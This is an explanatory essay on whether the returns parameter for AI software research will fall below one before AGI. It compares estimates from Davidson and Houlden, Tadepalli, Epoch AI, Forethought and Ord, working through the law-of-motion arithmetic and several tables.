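# Will the returns to AI software research fall before AGI?

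## What does r measure, and why does it matter whether it exceeds one?

Forecasters measure the returns to AI software research with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means every source of AI progress other than more computing power (compute), including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools that developers build around a model. The value of r matters because AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI software, and they may one day do all of it. At that point, software progress could keep speeding up without any new chips if r is above one, but the feedback from better software to faster research would fade if r is below one.

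Forecasters expect r to fall eventually, because software on a fixed stock of chips can only get so good, and close to that limit more research achieves almost nothing. They don't know how fast r will fall, and in particular whether it will drop below one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across cognitive work.

### Efficiency and the feedback loop

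Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, is the easiest part of software progress to measure. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released that language model, and 2026. On this one measure, training efficiency therefore rose 700-fold, which works out to about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months.

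Developers often use an efficiency gain to build a better model instead of a cheaper one, and model quality has no natural unit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore count an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This convention is workable once AI does the research. Before then, applying it takes some guesswork, which directly affects the estimate of r.

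Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the loop with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AGI runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AGIs need four and a half. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

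Progress speeds up instead if the second doubling takes three papers rather than six, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two AGIs finish the three papers in a month and a half, and from then on every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Taken literally, the toy model reaches infinite efficiency at month eight.

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so doublings come faster only if the number of papers needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two.

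### The law of motion

Economists had an equation for this long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 as a description of how research produces new technology, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

growth rate of A = constant × E^lambda × A^(−beta)

A is the level of software, measured as efficiency, and E is research effort at a given moment.

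Lambda is the exponent on effort. It is below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence on the value. At 0.6, doubling the research team overnight would speed up progress by about 52%, since 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52.

The exponent beta measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. If beta were 0.5, software that was four times better would grow half as fast for the same effort.

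The returns parameter, r, is the ratio of the two exponents, lambda / beta. Rising research effort increases the growth rate of software, in proportion to lambda times the growth rate of effort. Rising difficulty reduces it, in proportion to beta times the growth rate of software. When effort grows at a steady rate, these effects cancel and software growth stays steady only if software grows lambda / beta times as fast as effort. For example, if effort grew steadily at 20% a year and software at 30%, r would be 1.5 (invented figures).

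Along such a path, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as effort, so the ratio equals the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative effort. The definition uses cumulative effort because today's software rests on all past research on it. As Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a field that doubles its workforce does not immediately double its technology. On their accounting, 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people working for a year.

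So far effort can come from anywhere. To close the loop, suppose that AI does all the research and that compute stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then yields twice as much research labour from the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Put that into the law of motion and the two exponents merge:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda − beta)

Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(lambda − beta). A faster growth rate means a shorter doubling time, so the doubling time changes by the inverse factor, 2^(beta − lambda). Since beta equals lambda/r, this gives:

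next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(lambda × (1/r − 1))

At r = 1 the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above one, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below one, each takes longer. This is why it matters whether r exceeds one. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from software improvements alone, with compute held fixed. Under this equation, any constant r above one makes software reach infinity in finite time, so the equation must break down at some point.

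### What the two sides of the threshold look like

Forethought imagines that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts one month, and sets lambda to one for simplicity.

If r is 0.7, each doubling of software requires 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative research, so the total research ever done must grow to 2.69 times its previous level. The research workforce only doubles in that time, so each software doubling takes 2.69/2 times as long as the one before, or about 35% longer. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year.

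That is a lot of progress for a process expected to slow down. Forethought very roughly compares it with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time of writing, from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. An r below one rules out sustained acceleration, but it still allows a year of very fast progress, starting from systems that can already do everything an AI researcher does.

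With r = 3, each doubling takes about 63% as long as the one before: 19 days, then 12, then 7.6, then 4.8. If r stayed at 3, the entire infinite series of doublings would take about 82 days (arithmetic).

The one-month starting point is Forethought's illustrative guess and has little to do with r. Progress would jump when research is automated because automated researchers would be numerous and fast. Davidson and Houlden treat the size of that jump as a separate parameter; r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The choice of lambda also exaggerates the contrast between r = 0.7 and r = 3. With lambda at 0.6, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last at r = 0.7 and about 76% as long at r = 3 (arithmetic). For a given r, lambda affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

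### Diminishing returns at a constant r, and a falling r

The claim that AI research has diminishing returns is separate from the claim that r is falling, though it is easy to infer the second from the first. Much of the disagreement about r before AGI depends on this distinction.

Research has diminishing returns whenever beta is positive, which it is at every finite value of r. The table uses the formulas above with lambda set to one, and the last column also assumes that AI does all the research.

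| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 8 times |

Even at r = 3, each doubling of software requires 26% more research than the last. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but slowly enough for a growing AI workforce to more than make up for it. A constant r corresponds to a single row of the table, where each doubling is harder than the last by the same factor. If r falls as software improves, we move down the table and that factor grows. In the equation, r falls either because beta rises, as the remaining improvements become scarcer at an increasing rate, or because lambda falls, as extra researchers get in each other's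 way more than they used to.

Even if AI research now takes more people than it did ten years ago, that alone isn't evidence that r is falling, because we would expect the same increase if r were constant.

Forethought argues for treating r as constant over a long stretch. If each new idea improves software by some percentage, and the difficulty of the remaining problems varies by many factors of ten, then each doubling of cumulative work should bring roughly the same number of doublings in software. As indirect evidence, Forethought cites solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen for decades by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. That evidence concerns production more than research, though, and Forethought lists the assumption of a constant r among the more likely ways its analysis could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues instead let the strength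 of each link in the loop vary over time, and they warn that an acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may not last.

If r starts above one, it must eventually fall below one, because software can only improve so much on a given stock of hardware. Davidson and Houlden observe that no software will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. Every stock of hardware has a maximum efficiency that software could reach on it, which they call the effective limits. At that maximum, doubling research effort produces no further doublings in efficiency, so r is zero.

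This is why Davidson and colleagues describe accelerating growth as only one part of an S-curve. Their example of the accelerating part is the human population, whose successive doublings since the year 0 took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more ideas about farming, so r was above one on average, though it could not have stayed there indefinitely.

A limit on how far software can improve determines where r ends up, but not how it gets there. Returns could worsen steadily from the start, or they could stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Davidson and Houlden's model subtracts the same amount from r at every doubling, and they say this assumption could be very wrong in either direction.

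A hypothetical example shows why it matters when r falls below one. Suppose r is 1.5 on the day AI takes over all AI research, the first doubling of software takes 30 days, lambda is one, and r falls by 0.1 with each doubling. Successive doublings then take 30, 24, 20, 17, 15, 14, 14, 15, 18, 24, 38 and 76 days. Progress is fastest around the time r reaches one, when software has already improved 32-fold. The improvement reaches 1,000-fold after a little over six months.

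If the decline begins earlier, so that r has already fallen to 0.9 on the day of automation, and everything else stays the same, the first five doublings take 30, 32, 39, 52 and 82 days. After nearly eight months software has improved 32-fold, compared with about 2,000-fold in the first case. Davidson and colleagues put r for software at around one today, possibly slightly higher, so even a modest fall before automation could determine whether r is above or below one when automation arrives.

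### Human researchers now, automated researchers later

People estimating r today have to study research done mostly by humans. They compare the growth of software with the growth in the number of researchers, or in some broader measure of effort. This works because the law of motion holds no matter who supplies the effort.

r could be above one today without AI progress running away, because the threshold of one applies when research effort rises in step with software. The number of human researchers doesn't double when software becomes twice as good, and AI that helps with part of the research makes up only part of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues make a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the whole feedback loop between software and research as it currently stands, and find it too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently strengthening.

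Applying a value of r from human research to automated research requires a further assumption. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single quantity of effort, and explicitly assume that the same difficulty applies to all three as software improves. They also concede that researchers poorly understand how humans and AI systems differ at research, and how much extra intelligence helps.

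Beta seems safer than lambda to carry over from human to automated research, since it mostly describes how many improvements remain to be found. Lambda may change because extra copies of a researcher duplicate work in a way that extra speed doesn't. Davidson and Houlden calculate that 30 times as many automated researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times as fast. A workforce that grows partly by thinking faster could therefore have a higher effective lambda, and a higher r, than the human workforce behind the historical data.

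Accounting for experiment compute, by contrast, lowers the relevant r. Human researchers have had more of this compute nearly every year, whereas the scenario in question holds it fixed while only cognitive labour grows. What matters then is r for cognitive labour, which is lower than r for all inputs together. In Davidson and Houlden's version of the model, where cognitive labour accounts for half of the research input, it is half as large. An r of 1.5 for all inputs would then be 0.75 for cognitive labour, and progress would slow down. It is therefore important to check which r is meant in any claim that r exceeds one. Epoch AI similarly warns that the simple equation overstates the case for a runaway if experiments matter a great deal.

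The title question is about AGI, but r should be measured at full automation of AI research, because that is when the feedback loop closes. Full automation means that AI can do every task that human AI researchers do now. Some of the literature calls AI systems that can do this ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". AGI would be enough for full automation, because AI research is cognitive work, but full automation doesn't imply AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop. AI may get very good at improving algorithms while it still lags elsewhere, because it is often easy to check whether an algorithm has improved.

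If research automation comes first, some of the fall in r could happen before AGI arrives, as automated researchers quickly use up improvements. In that case, r would be lower when AGI arrives than it was when research was automated. Most forecasters avoid this issue by estimating r at full automation and assuming that AGI arrives at about the same time.

Even full automation has no single clear date. Davidson and Houlden define it as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. A looser definition would put the milestone earlier, when less of the available improvement had been used up, so a forecaster who thinks r is falling would have to give a higher estimate of r at that point.

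## How far above one is r today?

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research input behind it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates and reports central values between about 0.8 and 4. Its own estimate is 1.07. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as software and what counts as research input.

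Forethought does a crude version of this division for algorithms of all kinds. The median improvement in their efficiency on large problems was 28% a year over several decades. Between 1970 and 2014, US employment in computer programming grew about 12-fold and the yearly number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or very roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought puts little trust in this figure. Few programmers design new algorithms, and if the number who do grew by 14% a year, r would be 2.

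### Chess and four other fields

Davidson and Houlden, like Forethought, start from better figures, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho published in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The paper's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Whenever Stockfish's developers add an improvement, they estimate how many points it adds to the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Doubling an Elo rating has no natural meaning, so the researchers converted the points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in strength. They measured research input by counting the tests that the project ran on proposed changes.

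Both series have frequent entries, which is rare in software research. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, there is about a 13% chance that the true value exceeds the threshold of one (arithmetic). Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence against runaway growth, to the extent that AI research resembles work on chess engines. Each test takes computer time as well as a developer's idea, so 0.83 is arguably closer to r for all inputs than to the lower r for cognitive labour.

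For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they compared it with growth in the number of authors publishing relevant work.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Running the engine |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 | Solving problems |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training |
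| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Use of training data |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | Solving problems |

The estimates for these four come from a Bayesian update, which starts with a wide spread of plausible values for r, called a prior, and shifts weight towards the values that best predict the observed growth rate. For image recognition, this single observation left 90% of the weight between 0.8 and 2.4. An r of about 0.3, which Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy as a whole in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), therefore looks very unlikely for image recognition.

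But one growth rate isn't enough to test the law of motion itself, because it leaves no data to check the fit against. It also can't separate lambda from beta. A lambda of 0.6 with a beta of 0.43 and a lambda of 1 with a beta of 0.71 both give an r of 1.4 and predict the same steady growth. Most importantly for forecasts of r, a single average can't show a trend. If r had fallen from 2 to 1 over the period, average growth could have looked much the same as with a constant r of about 1.4.

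Epoch AI therefore puts more weight on chess than on the other four fields, even though their central estimates are all above one. Forethought puts more weight on image recognition because it is closer to the systems that might automate AI research. This choice between better data and more relevant data determines whether the starting estimate is below or above one.

### From image recognition to large AI systems

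Davidson and Houlden start with the r of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in several steps so that it applies to large AI systems that do their own research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Estimate for the efficiency of training image recognition systems |
| More capable models | 2.8 | Developers can use cheaper training to build better AI |
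| Gains after initial training | 4 | Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further improvements |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Past researchers could run more experiments each year |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Past researchers found easy improvements at each new scale |

A further deduction, for returns that worsen before automation, brings the estimate down from 1.7 to 1.2.

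The first two adjustments nearly triple r and the next two cut it by more than half, so it ends up close to where it started. This isn't reassuring, because the adjustments are large and mostly rest on judgement. Only the last one in the table uses a ratio of two measured rates. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found 16 months. For the value of more capable models, Davidson and Houlden had some evidence for a factor of 1.7 and some for 2.5, and they chose 2. Scaling the table's final r of 1.7 to match gives 1.4 with the lower factor and 2.1 with the higher one.

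Their range for the final estimate of 1.2 is 0.4 to 3.6. They set the bounds a factor of three below and above the central value instead of deriving them from the errors in the individual steps. A factor of three seems about right for a chain of steps like this.

### Efficiency in training and in running

Another problem with the starting figure of 1.4 is that it describes training. Once AI does the research, how many automated researchers a stock of chips can support depends on how much compute each one needs to run. More efficient training increases that number only indirectly.

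Davidson and Houlden convert gains in training efficiency into gains in running efficiency using the Chinchilla result, a 2022 finding about how best to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data. Developers who follow it increase both in proportion. Training compute depends on size multiplied by data, so a method that cuts training compute to a quarter lets developers reach the same performance with a model half the size and half the data. A model half the size takes about half as much compute to run. Allowing for other possibilities, they conclude that a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises running efficiency by a factor of two to four.

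The r for running efficiency would then lie between 0.7 and 1.4, with a best estimate of about 1. The adjusted estimate is between 1 and 2, because some methods save compute only when a model runs, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing a model's numbers at lower precision. This estimate doesn't require guessing how much a more capable AI is worth, but its lower bound is exactly the threshold of 1.

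Historical data suggest that the mismatch may be smaller than the Chinchilla arithmetic implies. In image recognition, OpenAI measurements reported by Forethought show that the compute needed for running models fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed for training them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months for running and every 16 months for training. For language models, Tadepalli finds that running and training efficiency have improved at roughly the same rate, though the two measurements come from different periods.

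However, some of the reduction in the compute needed to run models comes from more training rather than better ideas. Developers can train a small model for much longer than the Chinchilla result recommends, so that it performs as well as a bigger one. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), cited by Tadepalli, estimate that cutting running compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can do this only a limited number of times.

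### Two conditions instead of one

The estimates above treat all improvements in software as equivalent to having more AI researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough mediocre researchers could replace any brilliant one. Taken literally, the assumption means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

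Tadepalli's model therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI can already do. Writing better code with the same compute counts as efficiency, because AI could already write code.

Greater efficiency alone can raise research output only so far while some tasks still require humans. Suppose AI could do 90% of the tasks and cost nothing to run. Human researchers would concentrate on the remaining 10%, and their work would limit total research. That limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, sigma, which measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. If sigma is zero, extra work elsewhere doesn't help, and total research can reach only 10 times what the humans would produce alone. At Tadepalli's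 central value of 0.61, it can reach about 370 times that amount (calculated from the model).

Capability gains alone can't keep progress from slowing, for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks without needing less compute to run, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Improvements still get harder to find, so progress slows.

This gives two ratios:

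efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − sigma) × growth rate of research input)

Efficiency returns are the returns parameter r applied to running efficiency. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires each to exceed one, however high the other is.

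Tadepalli estimates that running efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year and that staff at the leading AI laboratories double 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency.

Estimating capability returns takes more steps, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 2.8 doublings a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that about 46% of that growth comes from software rather than compute. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's own tasks to estimate how much research work consists of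 long tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Combining these figures gives capability returns of 3.45.

That looks comfortably above one, but there is little data on long tasks. Tadepalli's calculation relies on 15 tasks that took humans more than four hours. Either including every task above one hour or setting sigma to zero would lower capability returns to about 1.4, and nobody has estimated sigma for AI research. Both changes together would lower capability returns to about 0.5 (arithmetic).

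To account for such doubts, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only efficiency returns are too low for one. In 7%, only capability returns are too low, and in the remaining 7%, both are. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

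Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and never reaches full automation, because humans always keep some share of the tasks. Its two conditions therefore apply to the period before AI does all the research. Once no human-only tasks remain, only efficiency returns are comparable with r in the standard model. The model also makes little allowance for superhuman judgement about which research to pursue, counting it only as greater efficiency at a task that AI can already do.

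### How fast is efficiency improving?

Tadepalli finds that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The central rate is a weighted average of four published estimates. The last column below shows the efficiency returns calculated from each estimate alone, keeping Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff.

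| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level of performance | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image recognition system to a fixed level of performance | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
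| Training gains that don't depend on the scale of the model | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first estimate is the closest to the quantity the model uses. Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues (2025) inferred it in *The Price of Progress* from the falling prices of models whose weights anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It covers only a short period and a small set of models, and its 90% range is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. The second and third estimates each come from about a decade of training data.

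The fourth estimate is far lower than the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of the model. It is hard to say whether those gains should count when compute stops growing, but the answer greatly affects r. If Tadepalli had dropped this estimate and kept the relative weights of the others, efficiency returns would have been about 1.26 by our arithmetic.

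Much higher rates also appear in the literature, but they measure something broader. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency, including improvements made after initial training, doubles every six months (fourfold a year). They assume that software as a whole doubles every three months (16-fold a year), because they also count the value of more capable models. The 16-fold rate doesn't fit Tadepalli's model, which already counts AI's ability to do new tasks under capability. Dividing that rate by Tadepalli's growth in staff would give an inflated r of about 3.2, before any correction for fixed compute (arithmetic).

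Inference prices have fallen even faster. *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. But prices are a poor guide to the returns to research, because they also reflect cheaper chips, commercial decisions and the extra training that makes small models better.

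The growth of research input is uncertain too. Tadepalli measures it by the number of staff at the leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise efficiency returns to about 4.4. Counting compute for experiments as part of research input would lower them to about 0.8 (calculated from rates that Tadepalli reports). The leading laboratories' staff may not be the right group to count, because the estimate with the most weight comes from openly available models, many of which other developers built.

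The figures also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the running-efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012. The formula assumes that input and efficiency both grow at steady rates over the same period. If laboratories began hiring faster after 2022 and the extra staff haven't yet had their full effect on efficiency, the ratio would understate r.

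### Does the time around the loop matter?

In all of these models, research speeds up as soon as software improves. Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this makes runaway growth look easier than it is, because real improvements arrive in steps. A better training method, for instance, helps with further research only after someone has trained a new model with it. Ord defines the "generation time" as the time one cycle of this feedback loop takes. It may be seconds for a change to the tools around a model, months for a new round of initial training, and decades for a new way of making chips.

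Ord starts from the same kind of equation as the other models, which takes software to infinity on a finite date if returns stay above the threshold. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + lambda − beta, but it exceeds one exactly when lambda/beta does.)

If each trip around the loop takes at least a week, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so software can't reach infinity by then. It can still grow faster than exponentially, because each trip may multiply software by more than the last.

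Growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though each generation is shorter than the last. Ord proves that infinite growth requires only that the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, which can happen even if the gains don't grow from one generation to the next.

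Ord thinks the generation time will probably hit a floor well above zero. If so, progress would accelerate while that time shrinks, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once it reaches the floor, and level off as software nears its limits.

The mathematics is sound, but it is mainly about whether growth could approach infinity, and Ord agrees that hardly anyone expects that. A software intelligence explosion requires only self-sustaining acceleration, and Ord's account allows for a long period of it. The generation time matters for r only if it changes the threshold of one or stops the acceleration early enough to make the threshold unimportant.

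Davidson and Houlden tested a version of this in a variant of their model where developers must retrain AI from scratch as progress speeds up. Every time the pace of progress doubles, the length of a training run must halve, so developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training rather than to improve the AI. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six. Retraining weakens both acceleration and any slowdown, but the threshold stays at r = 1. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year barely changes, at 57% with retraining and 56% without it.

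But this variant omits a minimum length for training runs, which is central to Ord's argument. To illustrate, suppose a run takes 90 days at first and can never take less than 30. If each doubling of pace requires six doublings of software, runs would reach that minimum after software had improved about 700-fold. If the minimum were 3 days, software would have to improve several hundred million-fold. So a minimum could end the acceleration early or hardly matter, depending on its length, which nobody knows.

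Those numbers assume an r of about 2.5. At Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times, a million-fold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled, even if r stayed constant and retraining took no time (calculated from their formula). With r that close to one, acceleration is so gradual that a fall in r would probably end it before a minimum training time did. Ord's objection is strongest if r is well above one.

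Training time may also limit progress from the first day of full automation. Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, software progress jumps to eight times its previous speed, which would mean a doubling roughly every 11 days. Initial training of the most powerful models takes months, so software would double several times before a new model could use all of those improvements. Forethought expects developers to find ways around this. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could make each run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. They could also work on improvements that don't need a new model. Ord replies that such improvements cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and that they would soon run out of gains unless the underlying model improved too. The two sides disagree about how much progress depends on training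 new models, which neither has measured.

Ord also points out that returns measured over a limited range can't establish what happens beyond it. An r above one today is some evidence of future acceleration, but without strong assumptions about the equation, it can't show that the acceleration will last.

### The size of the margin

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is above one by about 15% of a standard error on a logarithmic scale. If 1.07 were the true value, the standard error would have to be about 13 times smaller for a 95% range to exclude one (arithmetic). Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is slightly higher, but their range still implies about a 40% chance that r is below one.

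Only two of the published ranges that Tadepalli compares include no values below one: Forethought's rough 1 to 4 and Ho and Whitfill's range for language models. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (range 0.73 to 2.09). The language model result is the best reason to think that r is clearly above one today, since language models are the systems most likely to automate research. But it comes from a period when compute was growing quickly, so it can't by itself show that r would exceed one on a fixed stock of chips.

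Watching the pace of progress wouldn't quickly show whether r is above one either. If lambda is one and AI does all the research, each doubling of software would take about 4% less time than the last at an r of 1.07, and about 5% more at 0.93 (arithmetic). Current measurements of efficiency are far too noisy to detect a difference that small over one or two doublings.

A fall of less than 7% would take r from 1.07 to below one. Davidson and Houlden lower r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for returns worsening before automation, a reduction about seven times as large as the 0.07 gap between 1.07 and one.

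## How much could r fall before AGI arrives?

The deduction from 1.7 to 1.2 comes from a simple rule. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every order of magnitude (factor of ten) of software progress and reaches zero when software hits its effective limits. If r0 is the starting value, D is the number of orders of magnitude between the starting point and the limit, and x is the number covered so far, then:

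r = r0 × (1 − x/D)

Halfway to the limit, counted in orders of magnitude, r is half its starting value.

They expect r to fall somewhat before automation because returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and software may become more like the average field. This comparison doesn't show how fast r will fall or whether the decline will be linear.

They start from an r of 1.7 and put the limit about 10 orders of magnitude away. If r falls evenly to zero at the limit, it drops by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of progress. They allow for three orders of magnitude by 2030, which would lower r by 0.51, to about 1.2.

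### Checking the step from 1.7 to 1.2

Three orders of magnitude by 2030 is slightly more than they would get at the pace they cite, Epoch AI's estimate that better training algorithms deliver an order-of-magnitude improvement about every two years. Five years at that pace gives 2.5 orders, which would leave r at about 1.28. The difference in r is small compared with their range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The history of the 0.5 deduction is more worrying. In an earlier version, posted in an online discussion, Davidson multiplied 0.17 by six orders of magnitude instead of three and got a loss of 1.02 by 2030, which would have left r at 0.68. He then cut the loss to about 0.5, saying that r would fall less once improvements made after initial training were included, but he didn't explain why. If anything, we might expect extra improvements to use up the remaining distance faster. But six orders of magnitude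 would take twelve years at the stated pace, so 1.02 was probably too large anyway.

The distance of 10 orders of magnitude also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that 11 orders will remain after full automation of AI research. When they start a version of their model from today's AI, they add three for the progress before full automation, which makes 14. Over a longer distance, r would fall more gradually.

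| Orders of progress by 2030 | Orders from today's software to the limit | r in 2030, starting from 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (as published) | 10 | 1.19 |
| 2.5 (one every two years) | 10 | 1.28 |
| 6 (earlier version, before the cut) | 10 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.34 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 1.40 |

If progress continues at its historical pace, the published deduction seems somewhat too large under the paper's own assumptions. But AI systems that do part of the research could speed up progress before full automation.

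### How much progress is left before r reaches one

Setting r to one in the rule and solving for x gives the amount of software progress left before the threshold:

x = D × (1 − 1/r0)

The table applies this formula with D = 10. The starting values are 1.7 and 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden, 1.4 for image recognition, and 1.07 from Tadepalli.

| Starting r | Orders of progress before r reaches one | The same progress as a multiple | Years at 0.5 orders a year | Years at 1.2 orders a year |
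|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.1 | 13,000-fold | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.9 | 720-fold | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 46-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.07 | 0.65 | 4.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.5 |

When r starts close to one, small errors in the starting value matter a lot. If r starts at 1.2 instead of 1.07, software can improve by another factor of ten before r reaches one. The number of orders of magnitude software can improve before that point is also proportional to D, the distance to the limit. If r starts at 1.7, it reaches one after 2.5 orders of magnitude when the limit is 6 away, and after 6.6 when the limit is 16 away.

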